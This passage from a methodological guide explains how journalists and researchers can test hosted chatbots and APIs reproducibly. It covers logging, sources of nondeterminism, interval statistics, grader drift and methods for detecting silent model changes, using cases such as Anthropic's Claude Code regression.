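| Routing | Unknown | Save any model label and repeat the question |

An experiment group is a set of users who receive a trial version of the service, like the small group that had the new GPT-4o before its release in April 2025. Users may not know they are in one. A routing assignment can also last longer than one chat, for example if the service keeps sending a user to the same faulty server.

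The control for turning off memory may be missing or may not clear everything. Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of the memory shared between chats. ChatGPT Health, the app's dedicated health mode, did not offer Temporary Chat, so they put each question in a separate conversation and deleted that conversation immediately afterwards. De la Fuente and colleagues used a reset command after every question when testing Meta AI, but could not rule out that something carried over. Wang and colleagues used a new browser profile for each trial, because a website can also recognise a returning visitor by cookies or browser characteristics.

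Choosing a mode doesn't guarantee that the app will use it. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT Health by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. If the researchers had recorded only the mode they selected, they would have counted eight ordinary ChatGPT answers as Health answers.

A fresh session on a new account is unusual. Regular users have saved memories, past chats and custom instructions, and they ask follow-up questions. Fresh sessions are good for comparing models because they remove many differences between users, but the results mainly show what a newcomer would see on the first question.

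### A fault that appeared only after an hour's pause

Some faults can't occur in a fresh session. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

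The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can use its reasons for editing a file or running a command. It also caches text that the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to reduce the cost of this reprocessing by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned.

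A programming error repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working but increasingly lacked the reasons for its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic thinks the repeated deletions also used up users' allowances faster by keeping the cache from working. It released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic made a third change, adding a system prompt instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers, usually, to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

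The first two changes overlapped and the third came later, so a user of Opus 4.6 would have had this sequence:

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High effort by default |
| 4–25 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, with the fault in resumed sessions |
| 7–9 April | High effort, with the fault in resumed sessions |
| 10–15 April | High effort, without the fault |
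| 16–20 April | High effort, with the length limits |
| After the 20 April release | High effort, without the limits |

A tester who opened a new session for each task could have noticed the lower effort or the length limits, but could not have triggered the March fault. A tester who held a long conversation without a break would have missed it too. To find it, the tester would have had to do some work in a session, leave it idle for more than an hour, resume it and compare the results with those from a session without the pause. Few testers would have thought of that without user reports.

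Even Anthropic's staff at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. Staff were part of a server experiment that did not include the public. A separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An outsider who tries several times to reproduce a reported problem and fails therefore has only weak evidence that the users were wrong.

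Anthropic says the API was unaffected throughout. A tester who sent programming tasks to Opus 4.6 through the API could have truthfully reported no decline while Claude Code users experienced one.

### A small test grid

A tester can find out whether the interface, the account or the session affects a chatbot's answers by varying all three. Suppose a journalist wants to know under what conditions a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline. The journalist sets up two accounts, each with access to the app and the API, and asks the question in both fresh and continued sessions. In a continued session, the journalist first asks about polling hours, waits 70 minutes and then asks for the deadline. An ordinary API request doesn't include the conversation history, so the test script must resend the earlier exchange.

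With 20 trials in each of the eight combinations, the numbers of wrong answers might look like this invented example:

| Session | Account A, app | Account B, app | Account A, API | Account B, API |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Continued | 11 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

On both accounts, most of the errors occurred in continued app sessions. The API produced few errors when given a similar earlier exchange, so the likely source is something the app does with an existing conversation. The journalist could shorten the pause to five minutes to see whether the waiting time matters.

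Other patterns would point elsewhere:

| Where the errors are common | What this suggests | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | A cause that they share, such as the weights | The journalist's own answer key is wrong |
| The app only | The app's system prompt, search, filters or defaults | The app uses a different model |
| The API only | The app has a safeguard or source of information that the API lacks | The test script has a mistake in it |
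| One account only | Memory, settings, region or experiment group | That account's requests go to a faulty server |
| Continued sessions only, on both interfaces | The earlier exchange misleads the model | The service changed while the journalist waited |
| Fresh sessions only | The earlier exchange contains useful information | The fresh trials ran at a different time |
| One combination only | Several conditions have to coincide | Chance |

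The journalist should mix the combinations throughout the test instead of finishing one before starting the next. If all the app trials ran in the morning and all the API trials in the afternoon, an update at noon would look like a difference between interfaces. The 70-minute wait makes mixing harder, but the journalist can start the continued sessions first and run fresh ones at the same time as the second question.

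Wang and colleagues ran parts of such a grid on 200 questions about social bias. Three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. All three had the same subscription tier, and the study sent its requests from one network, so the check is weak evidence about free accounts or users in other regions. Scores in the main runs were also close to those from single questions in fresh conversations, at 84.0 and 83.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.9 and 93.7 percent for GPT 5.3 Instant.

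The paper describes those main runs inconsistently, though. Its main text describes a fresh chat for every question, while an appendix describes sending all 200 questions in one browser session, so that later ones arrived with conversation history. The similar scores suggest that this made little difference on that benchmark, but it could matter a great deal in a test where earlier answers might influence later ones. A saved conversation identifier for each question would show which setup was used.

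### What to record

A tester should save every request and response when it happens, because some of the details may be impossible to recover later. A log entry for one API trial might contain the following (the values are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time in UTC | Sent 2026-03-04 15:22:07; answered 15:22:11 |
| Interface | API, directly from the provider |
| Identifier requested | examplechat-latest |
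| Served-model string | examplechat-2026-02-18 |
| Full input | System prompt, earlier messages and question, saved exactly as sent |
| Hash of the input | SHA-256: 3b7e…c41a |
| Parameters | Temperature 0.7; limit of 500 tokens; web search off; others at default |
| Raw output | The complete response, including the stop reason and any filter results |
| Request ID | req_8f31…d2 |
| Errors and retries | First attempt timed out at 15:21:36; second succeeded |
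| Account | Research account B, paid tier, Ohio |
| Client version | Provider's software library 4.2.1; test script version 17 |
| Session | Fresh; trial 7 of 20 |

The tester in this example requested an alias, so the served-model string is the only field that names a dated version of the model.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one space in the file changes the code, so two testers can compare hashes to check that they sent identical text. The log needs both the hash and the text because the hash doesn't contain the text.

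"Default" is an incomplete entry because providers change their defaults, so the log should include the documented value on the day of the test, if there is one. The client version can matter as much as the date. Anthropic fixed the idle-session fault in a particular release of Claude Code, so someone who hadn't updated might still have had the fault after 10 April.

A tester who keeps only the text of an answer loses information. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* shows a sample response with an ID, a time, a model name, token counts, filter results and a stop reason. The stop reason is "length", which means the answer reached its token limit. Without that field, a tester might criticise the model for not finishing.

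The same page also shows why a tester should save the request and response together. Its code requests gpt-4o with a limit of 50 tokens, but the sample response lists gpt-4 as the model and contains 200 tokens. The response is timestamped 17 November 2023, months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so Microsoft probably updated the code and kept an older response. In a test log, such a mismatch would make it unclear what the tester had measured.

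Saving raw output also lets a tester correct mistakes in the analysis. In Facchini's study, models had to decide whether to invest in a startup and state an amount on a single line. Of 248,401 logged responses, 251 did not follow that format. In one model's run, these were concentrated among certain founder profiles and late calls, so discarding them would have biased that model's result. Facchini had kept the original responses and recovered a decision from all 251.

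Apps usually provide fewer of these details, so testers need to save what is on the screen. Wang and colleagues stored the complete web page for every answer and logged timeouts, retries and unfinished responses. Copying the text can be less reliable than saving the page. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a passage that GPT-5.4 displayed before its final answer, so they selected the full text by hand. For questions about current events, testers should also record whether the app searched the web and which pages it cited.

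### Seeds and fingerprints

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced two features meant to make API results easier to repeat. The first, seed, is a number that the tester sends with the request. It sets the starting point of the sequence of random numbers used for sampling, so the same seed should produce the same tokens as long as the probabilities are also the same.

Very small differences in calculation can change the answer even when the seed is the same. In the earlier example, the right deadline had a probability of about 0.7311. Suppose the software picks the right deadline whenever its random number is below that deadline's probability. If the seed produces 0.7308, the answer is right. But if a slightly different calculation on another machine lowers the probability to 0.7305, the same seed produces the wrong deadline.

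The second feature, system_fingerprint, is a code the provider returns with the response. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options on OpenAI's servers. If the seed, the fingerprint and all other parameters match, the outputs should mostly be identical, but OpenAI does not guarantee this. The fingerprint also changes when the tester alters the request parameters, so a new one does not always mean the provider changed something.

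OpenAI demonstrated the seed parameter by asking a model five times for a short news item about Mars. With a fixed seed the answers were much more alike, though they still included four different texts under one fingerprint. OpenAI had also lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 for that run, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the seed contributed. Microsoft made a cleaner comparison, adding a seed while keeping the temperature at 0.7. Of three short stories, two were identical and the third began the same way before diverging. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers, but three stories are too few to show how often it produces them.

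The fingerprint is hard to interpret. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported sending 100 requests to gpt-4-turbo in about April 2024 and getting four different fingerprints, which appeared 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. OpenAI was evidently serving the model in several configurations at once, so two different fingerprints in a row did not mean that an update had just happened. When the developer repeated the test on 29 April, every fingerprint was new. That is better evidence of a change, because all the earlier fingerprints had disappeared. A tester needs to save the fingerprint from every response to see this.

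The current status of both features is uncertain. OpenAI has archived its 2023 guide and warns that it may refer to outdated models or APIs, but the features may still exist. In December 2025, Microsoft still labelled them a preview for its Azure cloud service and warned that some variation was not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint matched. A tester should check whether the chosen model accepts a seed and returns a fingerprint, and save both if so. If no fingerprint is returned, the tester should record that in the log, because a blank entry could also mean that the script failed to save it.

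### One missing field

Facchini's study shows how much a single omission can harm a test. On 14 September 2025, Facchini sent 21,600 requests to four models. A year later, only one of them, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. The study's main comparison over time therefore depended on knowing which model had answered under the name GPT-4.1 in 2025.

Facchini's program had written every prompt to a file, and the files from 2025 and 2026 were identical byte for byte. A change in wording or line breaks therefore could not explain why the results had changed.

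The program had not stored the served-model string in 2025. Facchini found billing records for three of the four models, with token totals within a few percent of the study's own records. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so for GPT-4.1, the model that mattered most, the only remaining evidence was the program itself, which showed which model it had requested.

Even so, GPT-4.1 probably answered. Facchini saved the string for all 226,800 requests in 2026, and it matched the requested name every time. That is only indirect evidence about 2025. Saving one more field at the time would have provided direct evidence with very little extra effort, and exporting the billing records soon after the test would also have helped.

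Even a matching string would have ruled out only a substitution that OpenAI reported in the response, so the change in results would still have been unexplained.

### What no outside log can contain

A careful tester can avoid Facchini's omission, but some information never leaves the provider:

| Question | What the tester can save | What only the provider can know |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The identifier requested and the served-model string | Which weights were running |
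| What text did the model receive? | The tester's input, the settings and any visible search results | Hidden instructions and any text added on the server |
| Which version of the service was it? | The client version, any fingerprint and dated copies of the release notes | The machine, the routing decision and the experiment group |
| Why did the model refuse? | The notice, the stop reason and any category | The filter's score and threshold |

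Testers should report whether information is missing because they did not record it or because the provider does not disclose it. A tester who did not save the served-model string can save it next time, but a better script would not reveal which experiment group an account belongs to if the provider does not disclose it. If testers write only that the exact model version is unknown, readers cannot tell whether the tester or the provider is responsible.

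If a provider disputes a result, the tester can give it the request ID and the time, and the provider may be able to find the request in its own logs. This works only while the provider keeps those logs, so a tester who sees a serious fault should send the ID promptly instead of waiting until publication.

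## Measure how much results vary when nothing has changed

A hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even when its provider has changed nothing. A tester needs to know how much results can differ by chance alone before treating a difference between March and June results as a sign of an update.

### Random sampling

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the token scores and the temperature. In the earlier example with two candidate tokens, the wrong registration deadline had a probability of about 27 percent at a temperature of 1. A journalist who asked 20 times would get five or six wrong answers on average, but about 96 percent of batches of 20 would contain from two to nine. One batch could plausibly contain three errors and another batch on the same afternoon could contain eight.

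Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, but some models, including GPT-5, don't allow it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 percent, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements, so a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Some APIs also accept a seed, but the model provider Cohere warns that updates to its models may invalidate a seed.

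Testers should check that their settings reach the provider. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the company's software for building AI agents used to drop a temperature of 0 from requests to Claude because the code treated zero as "not set". The API then used its default, near 1, even though a tester's own script would have recorded 0.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

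Identical requests often produce different answers, even at temperature zero. At that setting the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores vary slightly between requests.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

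*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes variation in an unchanged language model's results to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up additions differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The tester can't see or control this. The paper shows that a common explanation, that graphics processors (GPUs) carry out many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

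To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but even a harmless difference changes the text that the model continues from.

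The lab then replaced the relevant GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

Hardware also affects results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. Reasoning models write long answers, which gives small differences more chances to change the output, and their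 top two tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent on one set-up, while "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent on another.

Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated the variation by calculating with more digits, but users of a hosted model can't choose how many digits it uses. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the possible next tokens fluctuated around an average. They wanted to detect when a model has changed, which requires knowing how much an unchanged one fluctuates.

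Providers could adopt the batch-invariant remedy. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes, but these don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found that both of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations gave identical scores in every test on Llama 3.1 8B. But on Gemma 3 4B, every batch-invariant configuration of the two programs produced some mismatches, for example when the server processed a long prompt in pieces or reused earlier computations.

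Speed has been another obstacle. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that a single request for deterministic output could cut a server's throughput by 56 percent, and suggested that this might be why the technique was largely confined to debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking. The method in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

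If a service were perfectly deterministic at temperature zero, a journalist who asked it the same question about an election deadline 20 times would get the same answer each time, and the last 19 answers would add no information. To estimate how often voters get a wrong deadline, the journalist would have to vary the wording or the town.

### Ten runs with supposedly deterministic settings

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much results vary between identical runs on hosted models. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each set ten times, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

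On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The paper's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70 percent, which is the share of questions a model answered correctly in some runs but not in others. On college mathematics, with examples in the prompt, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of the ten runs, but only 3 percent correctly in all ten. No single run scored 75 or 3 percent, and the total score varied much less than this gap.

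Atil and colleagues also counted how often all ten runs agreed. On a logic task, GPT-4o chose the same option in every run for 99.6 percent of the questions but used identical wording for only 36.8 percent. On college mathematics, it chose the same option for 50 percent of the questions and used identical wording for none. Comparing wording therefore shows far more variation than comparing answers, so testers should say which they compared.

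These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the probable cause still does. Llama 3 8B gave deterministic results when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, which suggests that the variation came from how providers served the models. Longer answers tended to be less stable, so testers who need only a date can reduce the variation by asking for nothing else.

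### Putting an interval on a rate

A rate needs an interval showing which true rates are compatible with the results. The textbook 95 percent interval for a proportion *p̂* from *n* trials is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

The normal approximation gives poor 95 percent intervals for small tests. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the interval runs from about −5 to 15 percent, although an error rate can't be negative. If none is wrong, it runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that 20 good answers prove the chatbot never makes the mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and found that these intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

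Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For one wrong answer in 20, the interval runs from about 1 to 24 percent. For the journalist's three in ten, it runs from 11 to 60 percent. The exact method, which is more cautious, gives 7 to 65 percent.

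If a behaviour never occurs, the most useful number is the highest rate that the test can't rule out. At a true rate of *p*, the probability of no occurrences in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without an occurrence | Highest rate still compatible |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
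| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A journalist who finds no errors in 20 sessions can write that none occurred, but a chatbot that misinforms one voter in eight would produce the same result about 7 percent of the time.

### Comparing two dates

Suppose the chatbot gives 8 wrong deadlines in 20 sessions in March and 1 in 20 in June. Fisher's exact test assumes that nothing has changed and that the nine wrong answers could equally well have fallen on either date. If someone shuffled all 40 answers and dealt them into two piles of 20, the wrong answers would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 about 2 percent of the time. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 0.02, which makes chance a poor explanation for the drop.

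This does not mean a 98 percent probability that the provider fixed the fault. The test does not show why the rate fell. The observed fall is 35 percentage points, but a standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 9 to 57 points.

With 3 wrong answers in 10 in March and none in 10 in June, the *p*-value is about 0.21. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the test was too small to show whether the service changed. With no wrong answers in June, the *p*-value would fall below 0.05 only if at least five of the ten March answers were wrong. A re-test may therefore need many more trials than the original finding did.

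### Turns in one session

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but turns in the same conversation usually aren't. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in its second answer, that answer becomes part of the input for its third, so it may well repeat the mistake. The whole session may also run on the same model version or use the same misleading search result.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. For sessions of *m* turns each, it is

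1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the correlation between turns in the same session. An *r* of 0 means that turns in a session are no more alike than turns from different sessions, and an *r* of 1 means that all turns in a session have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 5 sessions of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 turns carry about as much information as 15 independent trials.

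The same 100 turns are worth more when the tester divides them among more sessions:

| Sessions | Turns in each | Design effect at *r* = 0.3 | Equivalent independent trials |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

If 30 of the 100 turns contained an error, a tester who ignored the correlation would report a Wilson interval of 22 to 40 percent. A tester who accounted for it by treating the turns as equivalent to 15 independent trials would report an interval of about 13 to 55 percent.

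In practice the tester has to estimate *r*, and five sessions are too few to do this well. Adjusted error bars exist for grouped data, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these were also unreliable in small tests. It is simpler to treat each session as one trial and count how many sessions contained at least one error. Five sessions then give a very wide interval, as they should with so little data. The same problem arises when a tester asks about 5 towns 20 times each and wants to generalise to all towns.

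### Spreading trials over hours and days

Separate sessions can also give similar results if they all take place within the same few minutes. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics problem to a dated GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 6,930 answers averaged 0.63, with no upward or downward trend. But average performance showed patterns consistent with daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20 percent of its variance and moved the score by up to 0.14 from trough to peak.

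They suggest that providers may use cheaper methods at busy times, but they had no data from OpenAI's servers to test this. The study covers only one model and one problem, so other models may not show the same rhythms. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of many hosted models, found day-to-day fluctuations in late August 2026, but no consistent upward or downward trend for any model.

A single batch would not reveal such a rhythm. Individual scores in the physics study had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten answers would often be off by 0.1 or more by chance. But if all the March trials ran on a Monday morning and all the June trials on a Saturday night, the rhythm could be mistaken for a model update, and running more trials at those same times would not help.

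A journalist could instead run five sessions at each of four times of day for three days, 60 in total, and repeat the same schedule in June. The differences between the three March days would give a rough idea of how much the service varies within a week. A longer schedule would average over more conditions but would also give the provider more time to change something, so the journalist should look at each day's results before combining them.

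### Fixing the rules and reporting every attempt

The tester should decide what counts as an error before seeing the answers. Suppose 20 requests produce 12 correct deadlines, 3 wrong ones, 3 answers that only refer the voter to an election office, and 2 timeouts. The wrong deadlines make up 15 percent of all requests, 17 percent of the answers received, and 20 percent of the answers that gave a date. If the tester counts every failure to give the right deadline as an error, the error rate is 40 percent. Each figure can be reasonable, but a tester who chooses among them afterwards can make the chatbot look better or worse.

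Testers also need to fix the number of trials in advance, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a common monitoring method that repeats a test at the 5 percent level after each new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. A journalist who keeps adding sessions until the *p*-value drops below 0.05 has the same problem.

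A report should include every attempt, including pilot runs, abandoned wordings, errors and retries. If a chatbot makes a certain mistake 5 percent of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once. One bad transcript is enough to show that the chatbot can make the mistake. But if the tester publishes it without mentioning the other 19 attempts, readers will probably think the mistake is much more common than it is.

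### Checking the grader

Testers often use another language model to grade the answers. If that grader is also a hosted model, it can change between March and June, and the chatbot will appear to have changed even if it hasn't.

For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 hosted models grade student essays. On 977 Brazilian essays graded from 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite's. These were openly named versions, so the study shows how much a change of grader could matter, but not how often graders change silently. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

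Grading each answer several times and averaging the scores does not solve this. Sunkavalli found that repetition made a grader's scores more stable but no more accurate, because a strict grader scores answers too low every time.

A better check is to have the model regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Li points out that because these answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the grader. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

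The tester should look at more than the average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a grader of proposals, it gave 93 percent of them the same score as one another. Of the proposals that had been in the top 30 percent, 59 percent dropped out. Correcting the average cannot restore a ranking when nearly all the scores are identical.

*PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can also become less accurate if the answers change. For example, a grader that handles a single deadline well might fail when an updated chatbot starts listing separate deadlines for online and postal registration. The fixed set would not reveal this, so someone should also check a fresh sample of answers on each test date.

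The sample of gradings checked by hand should include answers the grader marked right as well as those it marked wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 gradings by hand and found 98.7 percent correct, but they mostly reviewed answers that the software had marked wrong or could not read. Such a check would find correct answers marked wrong, but few wrong answers marked right. Even a good grader may not be accurate enough to measure rare behaviours. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, a measured rate of 1 percent could consist entirely of its mistakes.

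The grader's accuracy also needs an interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that finds 264 of the 300 cases people identified. That is 88 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 84 to 91 percent.

To grade answers about a registration deadline, the journalist may not need a model, since a short script can compare the date in each answer with the official one. For answers that require judgement, the journalist can have the same model grade the March and June answers together on one day, in random order and with the collection dates removed. This is possible only if the journalist saved the March answers as well as their scores.

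## Check whether the service has changed

A tester who finds no announcement of a change between March and June can look for evidence of one in the service's output. The tester needs a sample of answers from each date, collected with the same prompts and settings, and a way to tell whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

For each prompt, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, and these probabilities together are called a distribution. The service's distribution is *P* in March and *Q* in June. The tester starts by assuming that *P* = *Q*, meaning that the service still answers the test prompts as it did before, and rejects this assumption only if the observed samples would be very unlikely under it.

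Comparing the distributions of full answers can reveal changes that don't affect the error rate. A chatbot might give the wrong registration deadline equally often in both months but phrase its answers quite differently in June. Fisher's exact test on the error counts would not detect this change, but a comparison of the full text could.

A tester who expects to repeat a test should collect a reference sample along with the first results. With an open model, anyone can generate that sample later from the published weights, but nobody outside OpenAI can sample an earlier version of ChatGPT.

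### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, presented a way to compare two services by the text they produce. They took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and had the model on each service continue every passage about ten times, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens. For any two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token.

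If the service hasn't changed, a March answer should resemble a June answer about as closely as it resembles another March answer. The test measures any departure from this:

*D* = *s*(*P*, *P*) + *s*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*s*(*P*, *Q*)

Here *s* is the average number of matching positions between two answers drawn from the distributions in brackets. Suppose two March answers match at 20 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two June answers. Then *D* is 0 if a March answer and a June answer also match at 20 positions on average, and 12 if they match at only 14.

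A permutation test shows whether a *D* of 12 is larger than chance would usually produce. The tester pools the March and June answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *D*. After 1,000 random splits, the *p*-value is the share that produced a *D* of at least 12. If four did, the *p*-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't always need to guess which subject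 a change affected.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

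The method needs only text, and the tester can choose the prompts. A journalist who in March saved 20 answers about each of several towns' deadlines already has a reference sample on the subject they are testing.

### Tracking the probabilities behind one token

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. In the earlier example, the right deadline had a probability of 0.73 and the wrong one 0.27, so their log probabilities were about −0.31 and −1.31.

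Chauvin and colleagues used them to build a very cheap monitor. It sends the letter "x", requests a single token in reply and saves the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so one different value proves nothing. The monitor therefore repeats the request and averages each token's log probability in each of the two periods. The test statistic is the average size of the shift:

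*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

where *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the first and second period, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a response doesn't list one of these tokens, it receives the lowest value in that response's list. A permutation test then gives the *p*-value, as before.

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of the two deadlines from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.70 and 0.30. The log probabilities shift by about 0.04 and 0.11, which makes *S* about 0.07. If the averages normally move by less than 0.01, a few dozen requests are enough to detect the update. A tester who counted only wrong deadlines would need more than 3,000 answers on each date for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

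To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them slightly further, removing some weights or adding random noise. They rated each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a real change scores higher than one involving no change. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.67 for Model Equality Testing, and could detect a single step of extra training. It was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common training technique that changes the weights much less.

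The main obstacle is access. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, only 23 percent returned log probabilities.

### Inputs on the edge between two answers

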